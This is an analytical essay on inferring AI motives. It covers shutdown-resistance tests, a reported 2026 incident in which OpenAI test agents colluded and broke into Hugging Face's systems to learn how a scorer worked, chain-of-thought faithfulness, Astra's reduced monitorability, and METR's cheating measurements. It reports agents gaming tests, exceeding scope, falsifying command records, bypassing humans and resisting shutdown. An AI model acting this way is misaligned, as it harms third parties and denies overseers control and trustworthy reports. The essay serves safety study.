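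Some people think the models' behaviour matters more than their motives. In The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* (2025), Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI says that however long people argue about experimental details, models are getting better at doing things their developers did not intend as they become more capable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, says that companies don't want such behaviour "even in contrived scenarios". The DeepMind investigators partly agree, accepting that ambiguous instructions could lead an AI agent to do real harm by accident.

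The tests are worth taking seriously because a program that controls machinery and won't stop puts the people near it in the same danger whatever its motive. The motive still matters to whoever has to prevent the next incident. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misjudged its priorities, but a model that puts its own survival first would need different training, and good results with clear instructions might give its developers false confidence.

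### Missing two sides of the triangle

Smith and colleagues explain why motives are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. They adopt Dennett's intentional stance and picture beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle in which an observer who knows any two can often work out the third. If a dog that wants food creeps towards an unattended plate, we can infer that it believes nobody is watching. Observers usually have a good idea of what an animal wants, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations.

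Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Training adjusts a model to reduce its prediction errors, but this does not show that the model thinks about prediction errors, just as evolution does not show that a dog thinks about how many descendants it has. An observer therefore often sees only what the model does, and has to guess both its belief and its desire. This is a practical version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved cannot be solved from behaviour alone.

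A model's beliefs are also less stable. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. They think the instruction may really have changed its belief about itself. After a less plausible prompt, it nearly always stopped role-playing when asked. So an experimenter who tells a model that it will be wiped may have changed what it believes, prompted it to role-play, or done neither.

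Researchers can check an interpretation of an animal's behaviour by changing the circumstances. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it still whines when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can similarly change a model's prompt, but every new prompt can also change the model's beliefs or suggest another role. Nor can they check what a text-only chatbot communicates against its other behaviour, as they can with a dog or a person. The shutdown tests have an advantage here, because the models in them could act.

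### When a useful attribution is evidence

The task reading made correct predictions about when models would comply. Philosophers disagree about whether this is evidence that the models really had the goal of finishing their tasks.

Dennett defines an intentional system as any system that an observer can predict well from the intentional stance. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the usefulness of the stance as evidence of agency rather than as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that its owner can drive but is not the ability itself. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains what they observe, and do not regard it as merely a helpful way of talking.

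List adds that an observer should attribute agency only if doing so explains the behaviour clearly better than a description without it. A mechanical account of a thermostat is simpler than saying that it wants the room to be warmer, and explains its behaviour just as well. He says the same about a basic chess computer. For a system too complex for a practical mechanical account, he thinks attributing agency may be justified, even if the system acts only when prompted. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal.

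Freire and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that people see pursuit and fear in films of moving triangles, and that users credited ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, with understanding. People use intentional language so readily that its appeal is weak evidence about the system. Freire and colleagues therefore want independent evidence before anyone concludes that a language model really has intentions.

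Their examples count more against attributions that merely feel natural than against those that correctly predict what will happen in new conditions, which nobody's impression of ELIZA's sympathy could do. By List's standard, the evidence that some models pursue the tasks people give them is therefore fairly good, although such a goal may last no longer than the conversation. In 1,000 runs, Gemini never resisted a shutdown after submitting its answers, although the survival reading, which feels at least as natural as the task reading, predicted that it would.

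## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: reading motives from agents' own records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

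It was strange for the agents to attack a real company to pass a test, especially when they could already pass it. Within hours of starting their message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the calculated flags for full marks, but hundreds of them kept working for days instead.

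### What the investigators read

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published a separate report on the same day.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.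 Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

### Why the flag was not enough

The agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym. From it they concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified weakness. Many of them could not get the flag that way, because the test's designers had unintentionally included impossible tasks. These agents thought they needed to make a fake success look real, which required knowing how the scorer worked. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, or even part of the scorer itself.

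An observer who knew how OpenAI scored the test, but not what the agents believed about it, would find all this effort pointless. One false belief explains most of it, and also why agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. An agent that had seen its flag too early called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to notice. Agents that only wanted the answer would have had no reason to avoid seeing it.

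The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
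| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so these totals give little indication of which mattered more. When GPT-5.6 Sol picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the tags carefully. They think the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of another agent's attempt might reveal either a solution or something about the scorer.

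The agents' actions are better evidence of their motives than the tags. Some set up "trip-wires", small programs that would report on the scorer to the board after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running. An agent that did this learned nothing itself and risked failing its task if the trip-wire malfunctioned. Another agent, which had assigned work to hundreds of others, hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the target programs. When the agents it sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

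Wijk and colleagues say that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined it hoping to find something worth sharing.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI describes the motive differently. It says in its report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and it treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July, based partly on Hugging Face's investigation.

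One of OpenAI's figures makes this account less convincing. In its tests, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents on the board were therefore working on tasks that probably had no solution to steal. Some may have hoped for one anyway, and agents did look for answers online at other times. But the scorer better explains why agents that already had their flags went on to attack Hugging Face.

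The reports agree that the agents wanted to pass the test, but disagree about what the agents were looking for to help them pass. The disagreement matters for preventing another attack, because keeping answers off the internet might stop an agent that wants answers, but not one that wants to know how a scorer works.

OpenAI also explains the behaviour from the design stance, which was outside the scope of the other investigation. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour, as it had rewarded the boat that circled for points. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. During one of the research model's training runs, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. OpenAI had also trained its models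 to work together through an official tool, and believes this made them more inclined to cooperate through channels it had not approved.

The training history helps explain why the agents were so willing to help one another, but an observer needs the transcripts to learn that the agents believed there was a scorer that read transcripts.

The reports also seem to conflict over whether agents falsified their records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record of a command differ from what happened, though all the cases they noticed were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different logs from the ones the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

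Researchers could test the explanation based on the scorer by giving the research model the same impossible tasks and truthfully telling half of its copies that the scorer checks only the flag. If the explanation is right, those copies should submit the calculated flag and stop. But OpenAI had locked the model away after the attack, so the investigators could not run it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

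### Did the agents know they were cheating?

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised they were doing something OpenAI had not intended. The transcripts suggest that many agents considered their work cheating, although Fortune had suggested in July that they may not have. One agent accepted that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it". Another decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that this would be manipulating a real person, and the agent that had proposed the email accepted the veto.

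Unclear instructions explained much of Gemini's behaviour in the shutdown tests, but they do not explain this attack very well. The agents were told that only the specified weakness counted, and they spent days trying to get round that rule. However, when OpenAI later tested models with the fuller instructions it uses in its products, they were over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

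A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it was not their job or saw no way to do it. Others reported problems to the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

All of this relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced them. Anthropic researchers tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

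In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six versions it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR later repeated the first experiment with hints too complicated to use without written working, and found that the reasoning nearly always showed when a model had used them. The attack on Hugging Face was much more like these harder cases, since an agent could hardly have carried out a plan lasting many hours without writing out the steps. Its reasoning is therefore fairly good evidence of what it was planning, but weaker evidence of why it cared about the plan. For example, a habit of helping other agents could have come from training and influenced every decision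 without appearing in the reasoning.

The agents also had little reason to hide their reasoning, since they did not seem to expect the scorer to read it. They openly discussed how to deceive the scorer and falsify their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been this open because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. A model that loses reward for writing "I will cheat" may learn to stop writing it but keep cheating.

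Later models' reasoning may reveal less. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the document published with the model, which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this means Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when it misbehaves. The decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard tests. In other tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors and concluded that models like it could do so under those conditions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

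OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. METR had warned in June that a model that appeared to misbehave much less than GPT-5.6 Sol might be better behaved, or might have learned to avoid detection. As a model's reasoning becomes less informative, tests that rely on reading it become less able to tell these possibilities apart.

### Failures that serve no stable goal

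So far the question has been which goal the agents had. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI failures serve any goal. When a model repeats a task, it should fail in the same way each time if it is pursuing the wrong goal, and in different ways if it has no stable goal.

They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

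Suppose A is the right answer to a question with four options, and four models each answer it 100 times. Ideally, A's share of a model's answers would be 100% and every other option's share would be 0%. In one version of the measure, bias² is the sum of the squared differences between these ideal shares and the model's actual shares, and variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared actual shares.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
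|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong in the same way | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Usually chooses B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Spreads its errors | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| More accurate | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.055 | 0.345 | 86% |

The second and third models are right equally often, but the second makes one particular mistake more often than others. The last model makes the fewest errors but has the highest incoherence, because incoherence depends on the kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

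Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, though about as accurate, so the rise was not only because hard questions need more thought. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Combining several answers reduced incoherence, and so did allowing the models more reasoning overall.

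The researchers predict that failures of future AI systems will sometimes look like industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. Their experiments don't support a prediction this strong. Most of the tasks had a right answer that the models were presumably trying to find, so the scattered errors mostly show that a model's skill is unreliable. A chess player who loses in a different way each time still wants to win. An agent with a stable but harmful goal could also show high variance on this measure if it pursued the goal in different ways or sometimes failed.

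The result also depends on which runs an observer counts. We can apply the measure roughly to the Hugging Face attack by scoring an agent 1 if it joined and 0 if it did not, with 0 as the right answer. If a share *p* of the agents joined, the error is *p*, the bias² is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so incoherence is 1 − *p*. Of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined, so their incoherence is less than 10%. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, only 3.5% joined, and incoherence would be 96.5%.

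The lower figure is more informative about motives, because most of the 20,000 never found the board and so never had the choice. Even that figure is unreliable, since the measure assumes separate runs and these agents were persuading one another. But hundreds of them tried to fool the same scorer over several days, which we would not expect from agents with no stable goal. They did this even though individual agents wasted effort, broke each other's work and changed their minds.

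### One model, three measurements

How researchers classify a model's behaviour can also change their estimate of its ability. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR normally reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

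| How METR treats cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving four honestly, failing two and cheating on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the cheating attempts are left out. Whether the model falls above or below the 50% line therefore depends on how cheating is scored.

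METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher estimates are for tasks much longer than any in the test. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

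Counting a cheating attempt as a failure means only that the model did not solve the task honestly, not that it could not have. This is a sensible way to count for an employer who needs the work done as specified. It is less suitable for estimating how much damage a model could do, because a model that gets past a test's rules to reach an answer may be able to get past other safeguards too.
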